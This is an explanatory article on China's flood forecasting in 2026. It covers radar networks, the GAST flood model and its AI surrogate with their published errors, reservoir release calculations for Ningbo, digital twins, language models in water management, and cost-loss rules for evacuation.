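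Those 48 minutes also have to cover the time people need to act. The national warning system can reach the responsible officials within a minute, so most of the delay comes afterwards, when someone has to wake a village or close an underpass.

### More radars around Nanyang

China has 842 weather radars and more than 100,000 ground stations, and its automatic stations are 9.8 km apart on average. A thunderstorm 5 km across can pass between two of them. Radars cover the gaps, but their beams rise with distance. A beam pointed half a degree above the horizon is about 0.4 km high at a distance of 40 km and 2.6 km high at 150 km. In a valley far from the nearest radar, rain may form or strengthen below the beam.

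Dolphin's remnants brought heavy rain in August 2026 to Nanyang, a city in Henan with mountains on three sides. Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026) reports that the city's weather bureau had four new phased-array radars, a larger conventional radar, and instruments that measure the air directly above them. A conventional radar takes several minutes to scan the sky because it has to turn and tilt its dish. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically and scans much faster, so a nowcasting program gets more images of a storm that may last only half an hour.

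The four small radars use the X band, with a wavelength of about 3 cm. They show fine detail but have a short range, and heavy rain weakens their signal. The larger radar uses the S band, whose waves of about 10 cm pass through heavy rain more easily. All five send out horizontal and vertical waves. Large raindrops flatten as they fall and reflect the horizontal waves more strongly, which helps forecasters estimate how much rain is falling.

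The bureau also connected its weather data to video cameras at underpasses, tunnels, river banks and mountain villages. If the radar shows moderate rain and a camera shows an underpass filling up, forecasters know something is wrong with the rainfall estimate or the drains. The network should make warnings earlier and more precise, but Global Times gives no figures for how much earlier they came during Dolphin.

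### When the storm stays, and when the rain is elsewhere

Zhang Xidi, deputy head of the weather forecasting office at the National Meteorological Center, told 半岛网 that typhoon rain is especially hard to forecast when a storm stays in one place or sends its moisture far away. Both kinds of storm occurred in the summer of 2026.

If Maysak's 600 mm fell evenly over its 25 hours in Guangxi, the rate was 24 mm an hour, which is heavy but not extraordinary. A forecast that had the right rate but moved the storm on after 12 hours would have predicted only 288 mm. Nowcasting could not have made up for this error, because a perfect four-hour forecast would never have shown more than 96 mm still to come. To learn that several times as much was on the way, the operators of a small reservoir needed a forecast, a day or more ahead, that the storm would stall.

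Bavi's record rain was hard to forecast because it fell far to the north, before the storm made landfall. Forecasters there had to predict where the moist air would meet the cold air, and even a perfect forecast of the storm's track would not have told them that. Niu Zeyi, of the Shanghai Typhoon Institute, said that the institute's hybrid model had predicted a landfall near Yuhuan 108 hours ahead, and had also correctly predicted where it would rain afterwards and how much. This is a developer's account of one storm, and it does not cover the earlier rain in the north.

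Zhang Xidi said the hardest rain to forecast often comes later, behind the remains of a typhoon, where extreme amounts can fall in a short time. By then the winds have weakened and the public may think the danger is over. Maysak's remains moved north from Guangxi and, together with weather systems farther north, produced a broad belt of heavy rain that hardly moved.

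## The flood model called a "super brain"

GAST, the model that Sun called a "super brain", is a hydrodynamic model, which uses the laws of fluid motion to calculate the depth and speed of water over terrain. A weather forecast predicts rainfall, but officials need to know how deep the water in an underpass will be to decide whether to close it. Hou Jingming's team at Xi'an University of Technology wrote GAST to run on graphics processors (GPUs).

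GAST is therefore a physics-based model rather than an AI model. The team trained a separate AI program, called a surrogate model, to reproduce GAST's results much faster. Sun uses one name for both, but the developers distinguish between them. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Rapid Forecasting Method for Flood Process*, list the GPU model and the AI prediction method as separate innovations. They say physical models are too slow for emergencies in cities with many pipes, gates and pumps.

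Both parts existed before 2026. Hou, Li and colleagues (2018) presented GAST under that name in *Application of efficient high-resolution hydrodynamic model to simulations of flood propagation*. They tested it on a once-in-a-century flood in Morpeth, a town near Newcastle University in England, where one of them worked. The surrogate existed by May 2022, when the team submitted a paper on it.

### What goes in

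GAST needs a rainfall forecast, a map of ground heights, a map of land types and a plan of the drains. *Rapid forecasting of urban waterlogging based on K-nearest neighbor and hydrodynamic model* (Pan, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up for Qinhan, a new district in Shaanxi province. The model divides the area into a grid of 2,821 by 1,305 square cells, about 3.7 million, each 10 m wide. Each cell has one of nine land types, which determines how fast water soaks in and how much the surface slows the flow. The drains consist of 1,393 pipes that meet at 1,402 points.

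The 10 m cells were a compromise, since smaller ones would show the roads better but take longer to compute. A 10 m cell is nearly as wide as many streets, so its single ground height may average a road with the pavement and part of a building. Drone surveys gave the team a 2 m terrain map of Haishu, a district of Ningbo on the Zhejiang coast. Liu, Hou and colleagues used it with 943 pipe sections and 19 outfalls, some of which empty into a tidal river (*Simulation and analysis of urban waterlogging process characteristics*, 2026).

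The rainfall forecasts used in Qinhan came from one of the CMA's regional physical models, which overestimated rainfall by 43 to 79% in the three storms that Pan and colleagues studied. They reduced the error to between 3 and 24% with a formula fitted to six years of earlier forecasts.

### The shallow water equations

For each cell, GAST keeps track of the water depth h and the flow in two directions, uh and vh. Here u and v are the eastward and northward speeds, averaged from the surface of the water to the ground. Three equations give their rates of change:

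∂h/∂t + ∂(uh)/∂x + ∂(vh)/∂y = i

∂(uh)/∂t + ∂(u²h + ½gh²)/∂x + ∂(uvh)/∂y = −gh ∂z/∂x − C_f u√(u² + v²)

∂(vh)/∂t + ∂(uvh)/∂x + ∂(v²h + ½gh²)/∂y = −gh ∂z/∂y − C_f v√(u² + v²)

In the first equation, the water at a given place gets deeper when more flows in than out, or when rain adds water faster than the ground absorbs it. The term i is the rate of rainfall minus the rate of absorption.

The second equation does the same for eastward momentum. The terms u²h and uvh are momentum that the moving water carries. The term ½gh², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, is the water's pressure, which pushes deep water towards shallow water. On the right, z is the height of the ground, so the first term is the downhill pull of gravity. The last term is friction, which acts against the flow. The third equation is the same as the second, but for northward momentum.

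The friction coefficient is

C_f = g n² / h^(1/3)

where n, the Manning coefficient, describes the roughness of the surface. Liu and colleagues used 0.015 for roads and 0.121 for green space. On a slope that drops a metre per kilometre, water 30 cm deep would settle at about 0.94 m/s on a road but only 0.12 m/s on grass. Streets therefore become the main channels in a city flood. The team gave rivers a coefficient of 0.0001, about 300 times lower than is usual for a real river, so these versions of the model are probably a poor guide to flow in the river itself.

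The equations are called "shallow" because they ignore vertical motion. Liu and colleagues note that they also leave out turbulent mixing, wind and the Earth's rotation. These simplifications are reasonable for a flooded street, but less so for water pouring down the stairs of an underground station.

### From one cell to the next

No one can solve these equations exactly for a real city, so GAST uses the finite-volume method, which treats each cell as a container with four sides. For the depth, each step is

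new depth = old depth + Δt × [i + (inflow − outflow) / cell area]

where Δt is the length of the step. Suppose a cell 5 m wide receives 1.5 m³ of water a second from the west and loses 1.4 m³ a second to the east. In half a second it gains 0.05 m³, which spread over 25 m² raises the water by 2 mm. Rain of 100 mm an hour would add only about 0.014 mm in the same time. Water from uphill can therefore flood a low street far faster than the rain that falls on it. Whatever leaves one cell enters the next, so the method doesn't create or lose water along the way.

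The difficult part is the flow across each side, because the two cells usually have different depths and speeds. Hou, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *A graphics processing unit-based robust numerical model for solute transport*, give the method for a version of the model that also tracks pollution. The program treats each side as a small dam that has just vanished. It estimates how fast waves would spread left and right, and computes the flow per metre of the side as

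F = [S_R F_L − S_L F_R + S_L S_R (h_R − h_L)] / (S_R − S_L)

Here F_L and F_R are the flows in the left and right cells, and S_L and S_R are the speeds of the two waves. If the water is still in both cells, 1 m deep on the left and 0.5 m on the right, the wave speeds are −3.13 and 3.59 m/s, and about 0.84 m³ of water a second flows to the right across each metre of the side. This method can follow a sudden front of water, such as one from a broken dam, without smoothing it away.

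#### Slopes and the edge of the flood

Uneven ground can create false currents in a flood model. For example, a still pond might be 1 m deep in one cell and 0.8 m deep in the next, where the bottom is 20 cm higher. The difference in pressure is ½g(1² − 0.8²) = 0.18g. The slope term has to cancel this exactly, and it does if the program uses the average depth (g × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18g). If the program used a depth of 1 m, the slope term would be 0.20g and the simulated pond would start to flow. GAST avoids this by computing the effect of the slope at the sides of the cells, together with the pressure.

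The edge of a flood needs special treatment too, because a small error there could give a cell a negative water depth. The program adjusts the depths at the sides of each cell so that they cannot fall below zero. It also uses a different wave speed, u + 2√(gh), where water meets dry ground. For still water 25 cm deep, this speed is about 3.1 m/s before friction slows the water down.

#### Water in the drains

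A second program, the Storm Water Management Model (SWMM), computes the flow through the pipes. The two programs exchange water at the street inlets, and the direction depends on which water level is higher. When the water in the shaft has risen above street level, or the street's water stands over a full shaft, the exchange is

Q = m A √(2g × difference in level)

where A is the area of the opening and m a coefficient between 0 and 1. With an opening of 0.1 m², an m of 0.6 and street water 20 cm above the level in the shaft, about 120 litres a second go down the drain. If the shaft has the higher level by the same amount, 120 litres a second come up into the street.

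High tides make this worse on the coast. Liu and colleagues simulated a once-in-50-years storm in Haishu at high tide, first with the rain peaking before the tide and then with both peaking together. The highest flow from three outfalls was 25, 44 and 50% lower when the peaks coincided, so a forecast of the rain alone would miss a large part of the problem.

### Half a second at a time

A step must not be so long that a wave can jump across a cell, or the calculation becomes unstable. The limit is

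Δt ≤ C × Δx / (|u| + √(gh))

where Δx is the width of a cell, √(gh) the speed of a wave in shallow water and C a safety factor. Hou, Shi and colleagues set C to 0.5. For 5 m cells and water 1 m deep that moves at 2 m/s, the limit is

0.5 × 5 / (2 + 3.13) = 0.49 seconds

Six hours of flooding therefore take about 44,000 steps. When all cells share one time step, the deepest and fastest water determines its length for the whole city. A river 5 m deep that flows at 3 m/s would halve the step to 0.25 seconds, even if every street were nearly dry. As in a weather model, halving the width of the cells requires eight times as much computation.

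GPUs help because each cell needs information only from its neighbours, so the processor can update thousands of cells at once. In one test by Hou, Shi and colleagues, a GPU was 10 to 45 times faster than an ordinary processor, depending on the grid. *A GPU-based hydrodynamic numerical model for urban rainstorm inundation simulations* (Han, Hou and colleagues, 2024) also reports much faster simulations for part of Xixian New City in Shaanxi.

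### Three million cells in 30 seconds

Sun gives the figure of 3 million cells in 30 seconds but doesn't say how many hours of flooding the simulation covers or what hardware it needs. Simulating six hours on 5 m cells, with the time step worked out above, would take more than 130 billion cell updates. To finish in 30 seconds, the processor would have to do over 4 billion a second.

By the team's own figures, GAST was much slower for Qinhan. On the grid of 3.7 million cells, it took 1,485 seconds (about 25 minutes) to simulate a 3.5-hour storm and just over an hour to simulate a 7-hour storm. At the faster of these speeds, it would simulate only about four minutes of flooding in 30 seconds.

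The surrogate took 17 seconds on the same area, so the reported speed is probably that of the surrogate or the whole package, not the physical model. Faster hardware could also explain the speed. Hou, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient simulation and prediction method for extreme rainfall-induced flooding processes*, used several GPUs at once for Xi'an, with cells of different sizes. But to simulate six hours in 30 seconds on the Qinhan grid, GAST would have to run about 85 times faster than it did in the 2023 paper.

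The Xi'an study also supports the first explanation. Its AI model was about 287 times faster than the physical one, so a result that takes the AI 30 seconds would take the physical model nearly two and a half hours. This is consistent with Sun's statement that adding AI cut simulation times from hours to minutes or seconds.

GAST computes the whole course of a flood, and an engineer can run it again with a pump switched off or a drain blocked. The Qinhan surrogate predicts only the flood at its worst, and only for conditions like those in its training data.

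### How the surrogate works

The surrogate takes little computation to run because most of it is done in advance. Pan and colleagues ran GAST for 100 storms and stored the flood each one produced. For a new storm, the surrogate uses a simple method called K-nearest neighbours to find the most similar stored storms and average their floods.

The program compares storms by five numbers: the most rain in one hour, in two hours and in three hours, and the total and average over the wettest three hours. The last three are nearly the same information. The distance between two storms is usually

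L = √[ Σ (difference in each number)² ]

Suppose the first three numbers for a forecast storm are 30, 45 and 54 mm, and the program compares storms using only those. A stored storm with 28, 44 and 52 mm is at a distance of √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 from the forecast storm, and another with 34, 50 and 60 mm is at about 8.8. If the program weights each stored storm by the inverse of its distance, the closer one gets about 75% of the weight. If that storm left 40 cm of water in an underpass and the other left 60 cm, the forecast depth is about 45 cm. The program does the same for every cell, without solving any equations.

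In the Xi'an system too, the physical model produced the training data. Hou, Guan and colleagues report a relative error below 10% for it.

### Where the surrogate fails

The Qinhan surrogate averages stored flood depths, so it cannot forecast a flood deeper than the deepest one it has stored for that place. Its largest artificial storms are the kind expected once in 50 years, or about 80 mm of rain in three hours by the local rainfall formula. Pan and colleagues describe the storm that hit Zhengzhou in July 2021 as a once-in-a-thousand-years event. Given rain like that, the surrogate would return something close to its 50-year flood, with no sign that the storm was outside its range.

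This limit is stricter than the one on AI weather models, since a neural network can go somewhat beyond its training data. Even so, Mirhoseini (2024), in *Learning Surrogate Rainfall-driven Inundation Models with Few Data*, warns that training a flood surrogate on scarce extreme events can be ineffective. Mirhoseini's remedy is to start the neural network from the results of a statistical method that needs fewer examples. A simpler remedy for a system like Qinhan's is to run GAST in advance for storms much worse than any on record. This takes computing time, but the team can do it in winter.

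Another weakness is that the five numbers don't include when the rain peaked or whether it had rained the day before. A storm usually floods more streets if the heaviest rain comes at the end, when the soil is wet and the pipes are full. Also, 80 of the 100 training storms were artificial ones that lasted three hours and peaked about a third of the way through. The other 20 came from measurements and past forecasts.

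The surrogate's inputs also leave out where the rain fell. The Qinhan grid is 28 km long, and a thunderstorm may cover only one end of it. GAST can accept different rainfall for different cells, but the surrogate would give the same map whichever end the storm hit.

The same goes for anything that changed after the training, such as leaves blocking an inlet, a pump failing, or builders raising a road by half a metre. In Haishu, the tide would have to be one of the inputs. The team could rerun GAST with the new conditions and retrain the surrogate, but not during a storm, because simulating 100 storms at 25 minutes each would take GAST about 42 hours on the Qinhan hardware.

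Other surrogates make errors in fine detail. *A Rapid Inundation Simulation Method for Urban Waterlogging in Plain Polder Areas* describes one that is at least 100 times faster than the physical model it approximates. Its errors were concentrated where the ground height changes sharply and along roads with kerbs. Errors at kerbs matter because a kerb often determines whether water stays in the road or enters a shop.

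### What the team has tested

The university's laboratory has a water tank with channels, a lake and a river, where researchers can set the inflow, the rain, the downstream water level and the drainage. Instruments measure the water's depth and speed and send the readings to a digital twin, a continuously updated computer copy of the tank. The tank is a good way to test the equations, because the researchers know the exact shape of the ground and how much water they put in. In a city, an error might equally come from an old drainage map or a bad rainfall forecast. Sun gives no separate accuracy figures for the tank.

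According to Sun, GAST's errors on key quantities are within 15% when compared with extensive monitoring data. Few comparisons have been published, but they mostly agree with that figure.

#### Qinhan

Pan and colleagues compared GAST and the surrogate with measurements from three flood-prone places in Qinhan, one of them near a hospital, during three storms in 2021 and 2022. The nine depths ranged from 12 to 50 cm. GAST's errors averaged about 9% and reached 13%, while the surrogate's averaged about 8% and reached 15%. Pan and colleagues say GAST's errors were no more than 10%, but four of the nine in their table are higher.

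The surrogate cannot really be more accurate than the model it learned from, so its slight lead is presumably luck. The measurements are also rough. Eight of the nine depths are multiples of 5 cm, and if they were rounded to the nearest 5 cm, a reading of 20 cm could mean anything from 17.5 to 22.5 cm, which alone could produce an error of more than 10%.

The bigger problem is that the storms were mild. The wettest hour in any of them brought 10.6 mm, about half the hourly rainfall expected once every two years under the local formula. Qinhan floods easily, and even this rain left half a metre of water near the hospital, so the tests are useful for judging how the system handles everyday flooding, but they are weak evidence for how it would do in a disaster.

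During a rainstorm warning in July 2022, the local platform that includes GAST provided continuous forecasts. Sun reports that the authorities switched from routine inspections to watching the places most likely to flood, and adjusted their emergency drainage. This is evidence that officials found the forecasts useful, but it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were. The 2023 paper can't show that either, because the team submitted it two months before the storm.

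#### Haishu during Typhoon Muifa

The strongest field result comes from Typhoon Muifa in September 2022, when Haishu had 367 mm of rain. A local platform built around GAST, separate from the software for Ningbo's reservoirs, continually updated its forecast of flood risk for the next three hours. Sun reports that the forecasts matched the actual flooding at most locations and that predicted maximum depths were off by 13% on average, but does not give the number of locations.

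Liu and colleagues published a check of GAST for 14 September 2022, the day Muifa reached Zhejiang, at five places in Haishu:

| Place | Measured maximum depth | Simulated maximum depth |
|---|---|---|
| Danisha Street | 0.29 m | 0.26 m |
| Tuyuan estate | 0.54 m | 0.52 m |
| 46 Xibei Street | 0 | 0 |
| Shangshu Street | 0.41 m | 0.45 m |
| Guangren Street | 0.68 m | 0.78 m |

The paper gives the largest error as 12.8%, for Guangren Street, but this seems to be a percentage of the simulated depth. As a percentage of the real depth, the error is 14.7%, just within Sun's 15%. The average error for the four places that flooded is about 10%, compared with Sun's 13%. The two figures probably come from different calculations, unless someone mistook the largest error for the average.

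For two streets, Liu and colleagues also compared the depth over time. They used the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a common score in flood research:

NSE = 1 − Σ(measured − simulated)² / Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than always giving the average depth scores 0. GAST scored 0.87 for Danisha Street and 0.73 for Shangshu Street, so it followed the rise and fall of the water fairly well in both.

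However, Liu and colleagues used measured rainfall, while the platform had to rely on forecasts. If Sun's 13% refers to forecasts issued before the rain arrived, it is very impressive, because the rainfall forecast alone is often wrong by more than that. If someone calculated it afterwards from measured rainfall, it shows only that GAST converts rainfall into water depth well. The platform's owners could settle this by publishing each forecast with its time of issue.

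Five places are also a small sample for a whole district. Percentage errors can't be used for places that stayed dry. If a street had no water and the model predicted 20 cm, the relative error would be infinite, so false alarms need to be counted separately. The paper also has at least one unit error. It gives flooded areas of up to 119,800 km², which is larger than all of Zhejiang, so the unit should presumably be square metres.

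#### Practising an evacuation

The team has also used its flood simulations to train people through a virtual-reality exercise. Visitors to the laboratory put on headsets that show a flooded version of Xiaozhai, an area of Xi'an. As the water rises, they follow emergency instructions to reach higher ground. Students were testing the system by January 2024.

The exercise could teach people how little time they have once the water starts to rise, which is hard to learn from a map. Sun reports no test of whether the exercise changes what people do. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving half of a group the headset and the other half a leaflet, then comparing how quickly each half finds a safe route in a drill some months later.

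Sun says the model can also simulate mountain torrents and dam failures. Simulating dam failures could matter a great deal, because two failed reservoirs caused most of the deaths that Xinhua counted after Typhoon Maysak. GAST's method suits the sudden wave of water in the valley below a dam, but is less suited to the breach itself, where the water falls steeply and the shallow water equations no longer hold.

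### Other fast flood models

A group from Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong has built a surrogate that forecasts a flood as it develops. *Efficient and intelligent forecasting of urban waterlogging based on UNet-KAN-SR modeling* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of it on a new administrative district in Beijing. One neural network predicts how the water spreads over a coarse grid, and a second adds detail using high-resolution data on terrain, buildings and land use. Splitting the job this way saves memory, which often limits how large an area such a network can learn.

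| | GAST in Qinhan | Surrogate in Qinhan | Network in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it gives | The whole flood | The flood at its worst | The next three hours |
| Computing time | 25 minutes for a 3.5-hour storm | 17 seconds | Under 3 minutes |
| Published error in depth | Up to 13% at three places | Up to 15% at three places | Typically 9 cm |

The Beijing network is slower than the Qinhan surrogate but predicts when each street will flood, which officials need to know. Comparing the two models' errors gives little indication of which method is better. The Beijing network's error looks larger, since the Qinhan surrogate's nine errors come to less than 3 cm when converted to the same measure. But those nine errors are for shallow floods at three known trouble spots, while the Beijing figure describes a whole pattern of flooding. The Beijing network also detected about 85% of the flooding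 in its tests, a figure that does not include false alarms.

Each surrogate is made for a single area. In *A highly generalizable data-driven model for spatiotemporal urban flood dynamics real-time forecasting*, Lou, Gao and colleagues (2026) are trying to build a network that generalises better. If they succeed, a small city without its own modelling team could use a network trained elsewhere, though it would still have to survey its terrain and drains.

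Hou's team is working on the rainfall instead. In a February 2026 patent application, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that combines forecast rain with live measurements during the storm. It uses a Kalman filter, which weights the two by their expected errors, much as a weather centre does when it makes an analysis. The flood model then runs again with the corrected rain. This could correct a bad forecast soon after the rain begins, but it would not help with a storm still a day away.

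Other researchers want to make the physical models fast enough to need no surrogate. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time pluvial flood forecasting model for mega cities*, used a supercomputer to forecast floods in cities of more than ten million people. Nan, Shi and Yu (2025), in *基于国产CPU/GPU平台的水动力模型异构并行计算*, spread the calculation over many Chinese-made processors and reached grids of around 100 million cells. They chose domestic hardware because China has trouble importing advanced chips and can no longer rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs. Hou, Shi and colleagues wrote their 2021 model in CUDA, so GAST may need similar changes to keep getting faster.

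## From flood forecast to reservoir release and evacuation

Reservoir operators use flood forecasts to decide how much water to release before a storm. Releasing too much can leave a city short of water, while releasing too little can force them to open the gates at the height of the flood to protect the dam. This choice is especially hard in Ningbo, on the Zhejiang coast, where CCTV reports that water resources per person are far below the national average.

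### How much room to make

The volume of water that rain brings to a reservoir is roughly

V = P × A × r

where P is the depth of rain, A the area that drains into the reservoir (its catchment) and r the share of the rain that runs off. If 200 mm falls on 100 square kilometres and 80% runs off, the reservoir receives

0.2 m × 100,000,000 m² × 0.8 = 16 million m³

A 25% error in the rain forecast changes this volume by 4 million m³. The real error can be larger when the forecast is too low, because soaked ground absorbs little of the additional rain. If all of an extra 50 mm ran off, it would add 5 million m³.

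Suppose the reservoir has room for 10 million m³, and the operators release another 6 million before the storm. If 250 mm falls, the inflow will exceed the available room by at least 4 million m³. If 150 mm falls, the reservoir will end up 4 million m³ below full. If the typhoon misses, the operators will have lost all 6 million m³, enough to supply a city of a million people for a month at 200 litres per person per day.

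The dam's outlets also limit what operators can do with a forecast:

room gained = (release − inflow) × time

With a release of 100 m³ a second and an inflow of 10, making room for 6 million m³ takes about 18.5 hours. Even a perfect forecast 12 hours ahead would let operators make room for only 3.9 million m³. Doubling the release would cut the time to under nine hours, provided the river downstream could carry the water. Larger outlets can therefore help as much as an earlier forecast. *“上蓄、中疏、外挡、强排”* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on Ningbo's flood defences, reports that the city has upgraded outlet pipes and flood channels for its Zhougongzhai and Jiaokou reservoirs, which greatly increased how much they can release before a typhoon.

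### Ningbo's 16 linked reservoirs

Many of Ningbo's reservoirs used to rely on general weather forecasts, as 凤凰网's *宁波34座大中型水库 马上有“气象管家”了* (2026) reported in June. A forecast for a whole district does not show how much rain will fall in the valley that feeds a reservoir.

Ningbo now gets a separate rain forecast for the catchment of each of its 34 large and medium reservoirs. 凤凰网's *从“经验估判”向“数据驱动”转变 宁波34座大中型水库有了“智慧大脑”* (2026) describes hourly forecasts for the next three days and six-hourly ones for the next week. The system alerts the reservoir's managers when the forecast reaches 50, 100 or 250 mm, and suggests an early release if more than 100 mm is expected within 24 hours.

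Sixteen of the reservoirs share a dispatching platform. Its AI model uses the rain forecast and current water levels to calculate how much to release, how much the reservoirs can store later and how much room they will have when the flood peaks. It updates this advice every five minutes, and human dispatchers decide on the releases. A full calculation for the Yongjiang river basin now takes 5 to 10 seconds, down from 5 to 10 minutes.

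Managing the reservoirs together matters most where one feeds another. Zhougongzhai lies upstream of Jiaokou, so if both release 100 m³ a second, Zhougongzhai's level falls but Jiaokou's does not. To make room in both, the operators have to release water from Jiaokou faster or earlier than from Zhougongzhai.

According to CCTV, the AI model's advantage is speed rather than accuracy. Speed lets dispatchers test many possible storms, though saving a few minutes on a single run hardly matters when a release starts a day before the storm. The old model would have taken four to eight hours to run 50 rain forecasts from an ensemble, while the new one could do it in four to eight minutes. Dispatchers could then see how often each release plan would leave the reservoir too full or too empty. CCTV and Global Times describe Ningbo's dispatchers rerunning the model as conditions change, but neither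 mentions ensembles.

During Dolphin, the city's AI models predicted the highest water level at 15 stations with an average error below 20 cm, according to 凤凰网. The article doesn't give the lead time, which matters because a forecast for the next hour is much easier than one for the next day. An error of 20 cm can also be enough to change a warning. On 10 August, water in the channels on the Haishu plain was only 4 cm above its warning level, while the Yongjiang at Zhenhai had peaked 33 cm above its own, Ningbo Evening News reported.

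The calculations also depend on instruments that storms damage. On the morning of 9 August, a flow sensor failed at Ningbo's Guangyuanqiao station, and a crew took 30 minutes to restore its data. Other automatic readings were sometimes wrong, so crews waded out that night to measure the rivers. A model that reruns every five minutes with a faulty reading will repeat the error.

### The ministry's digital twins

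A digital twin of a river or reservoir lets operators test a release before they open a gate. The Ministry of Water Resources is expanding their use across the country. *New measures to tackle flood risks* (Hou, 2026) reports that the ministry wants the twins to make flood forecasts earlier and more accurate.

Forecasting starts with data from satellites, river gauges and 240 rain radars owned by the water authorities. One program forecasts rain for the next six hours on a 1 km grid. Other programs convert the rain into river flow, calculate how the flood will travel downstream and compare ways of operating the dams, as Zhao Lanlan of the ministry's information centre told People's Daily.

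A system called HydroMPM takes three minutes to simulate 72 hours of flooding in the northern part of southern China's Pearl River basin, according to *KI-Technologie verändert Chinas Hochwasserbekämpfung* (2026), a report by China Radio International. At that speed, engineers could compare 20 release plans in an hour. At Miyun, Beijing's main reservoir, a digital twin produces more than 20 plans with one click, the Beijing news site 千龙网 reports.

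By late July 2026 the ministry had issued 549,000 flood forecasts and 2,437 water-level warnings since 1 April, when it says the flood season began. That is about 4,650 forecasts a day, or 225 for every warning. The counts show how widely the authorities use the system, but not how many floods it missed. The ministry also claims 90% accuracy for the main rivers at critical times, though People's Daily does not explain how large an error still counts as accurate.

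The benefits of reservoirs are easier to measure than those of the software. By mid-July, 5,268 large and medium reservoirs had held back 70.45 billion m³ of floodwater and prevented 1.46 million individual evacuations, according to the ministry's preliminary figures in 魏 (2026), *我国正式进入2026年“七下八上”防汛关键期*. Older operating methods would also have held back most of that water. To measure what the digital twins contribute, the ministry would have to simulate the same floods with the releases operators would have chosen without them.

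A flood simulation also doesn't show whether a dam is sound. Jiaokou has 121 points for measuring seepage under the dam, 32 pressure tubes and 19 sets of gauges on its joints. Staff still walk through and around the dam for two or three hours on each inspection. They are needed most during typhoons, when the drones that usually help them cannot fly.

### What language models add

China's water authorities also use large language models, which can search records, summarise reports and draft plans. The ministry's information centre developed one called Shangshan. In August 2026, Shangshan became the first model in the water sector to complete China's mandatory registration for generative AI services, according to China Daily's *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026). The ministry already uses it in flood control and in running dams and other water projects.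 Internet regulators reviewed the model under general rules for generative AI, so its registration is not evidence that it forecasts floods well.

The Tianhe system belongs to the company that runs the South-to-North Water Diversion Project, which carries water from the Yangtze basin to northern China. Xinhua's *China's mega water diversion project upgrades its "smart brain"* (2026) reports that version 2, unveiled in November, uses data from 27 satellites and 237 weather radars and cuts the time needed to assess rain and river levels from hours to minutes. The system can also suggest which gates to open when pollution or algae spread. Xinhua says it combines AI with scientific models, which presumably calculate the flows.

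A language model has no built-in rule that water is conserved. When asked for a reservoir's peak level, it may produce a plausible number without calculating it. Engineers avoid this by having the language model send the question to a hydraulic model and put the result into words.

| Tool | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic model in a digital twin | Calculate levels and flows for a chosen release | Correct a bad rain forecast or tell whether a dam is sound |
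| Fast AI model trained on simulated floods | Estimate the same levels and flows in seconds | Forecast reliably for floods unlike those it learned from |
| Language model | Gather data, find similar past storms, draft a plan | Calculate a water level reliably without one of the other two |

Ningbo's "flood agent", which passed a provincial review in October, appears to combine all three. A dispatcher types a request for a joint plan for Zhougongzhai and Jiaokou and within seconds receives one with the expected peak levels, flows and risks downstream. Preparing such a plan used to take about 20 minutes because staff collected the data and compared several cases themselves. The agent's flood model draws on a library of 13,125 simulated events, compared with 100 storms for the GAST surrogate in Qinhan.

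Dispatchers can catch some errors with simple arithmetic. If a plan has 16 million m³ flowing into a reservoir and 6 million m³ flowing out, the stored volume must rise by 10 million m³. An outdated gate limit or a missing village is harder to spot in a well-written plan, especially late at night. Wang Hao, a water engineer at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told People's Daily that large models still need better shared data and must account for both the physics of runoff and the operating limits of reservoirs.

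### When to act on an uncertain forecast

Under the cost-loss rule, officials should evacuate when the probability p of a flood exceeds C / L, where C is the cost of evacuating and L is the loss that evacuating would prevent. L excludes damage that would happen even after an evacuation, such as flooded houses.

If moving 10,000 people costs 3 million yuan and would prevent a loss of 60 million in a flood, officials should evacuate whenever the probability of flooding is above 5%. Across 100 storms that each have an 8% chance of flooding the area, evacuating every time costs 300 million yuan. Never evacuating costs 480 million on average, because about eight of the storms cause floods. Evacuating is therefore the right decision each time, even though about 92 of the 100 evacuations turn out to be unnecessary.

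People who have left home several times for nothing may refuse the next time. If each false alarm does F worth of damage to public trust, the rule becomes

p > (C + F) / (L + F)

If F is 2 million yuan, the threshold rises from 5% to just over 8%, and the same storms become a borderline case. No one can measure F precisely, and putting a price on deaths is even harder. When many lives are at risk, L is so large that officials should act even if the probability is quite small.

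A reservoir release needs a slightly different calculation, because if the storm comes, it replaces the water. The operators lose water worth W only if the storm misses, so they should release when

p > W / (L + W)

If the water is worth 12 million yuan and the release would prevent 100 million in flood damage, the threshold is about 11%. In a drought the same water might be worth 60 million, which would raise the threshold to 37.5%. This made Ningbo's decision difficult before Dolphin, when its reservoirs were short of water. Operators can also release part of the water and wait for the next forecast, as long as the outlets are large enough to release the rest in time.

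Both rules require a probability, which an ensemble can provide if its percentages have proved reliable. Without a probability, a forecast of 100 mm could mean that 100 mm is almost certain or that there is a small chance of 300 mm, and these would call for different decisions. Ningbo could improve its alerts by adding the chance that the rain will exceed each threshold.

### From a warning to an evacuation

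Cai Yiyou's weather bureau in Fujian gives advice 12, 6 and 2 hours before severe weather, and the local government organises any evacuation. Twelve hours is enough time to bring in rescue teams and buses or to move hospital patients. Two hours ahead, officials know much better which villages are in danger, but there is far less they can do to help them.

For flash floods, the Ministry of Water Resources also uses three steps, which Yao Wenguang, head of its flood and drought department, described to Xinhua in July. The first warning is based on a weather forecast for the next 24 hours. The second follows when measured rain reaches a danger threshold. Finally, sirens and lights near the stream signal that people should leave, and these can go off without an outside order.

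Each small area is supposed to have a named person responsible for moving its residents. The plan must specify who needs to move, when and where, and how to keep them from returning too soon. If officials cannot judge the danger, they are to move children and elderly, ill or disabled people first. This fits the cost-loss rule, since these people need more time and a late warning would harm them more.

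The ministry also wants to avoid large evacuations at night, so officials must often act on a forecast at dusk instead of waiting until 2 am for a rain gauge to confirm it. They will order more unnecessary evacuations, but fewer people will have to cross flooded roads in the dark.

Reservoir releases need their own warnings, and operators also need to explain them, because residents downstream may see only the open gates. On 13 August, Ningbo's water bureau responded to complaints that releases cause floods. It explained that a reservoir emptied in advance can hold back the peak, but once it is full, operators have to let water through to save the dam. The next day, after Dolphin had passed and with several reservoirs more than 90% full, the bureau told people to keep away from rivers because releases could raise them suddenly.

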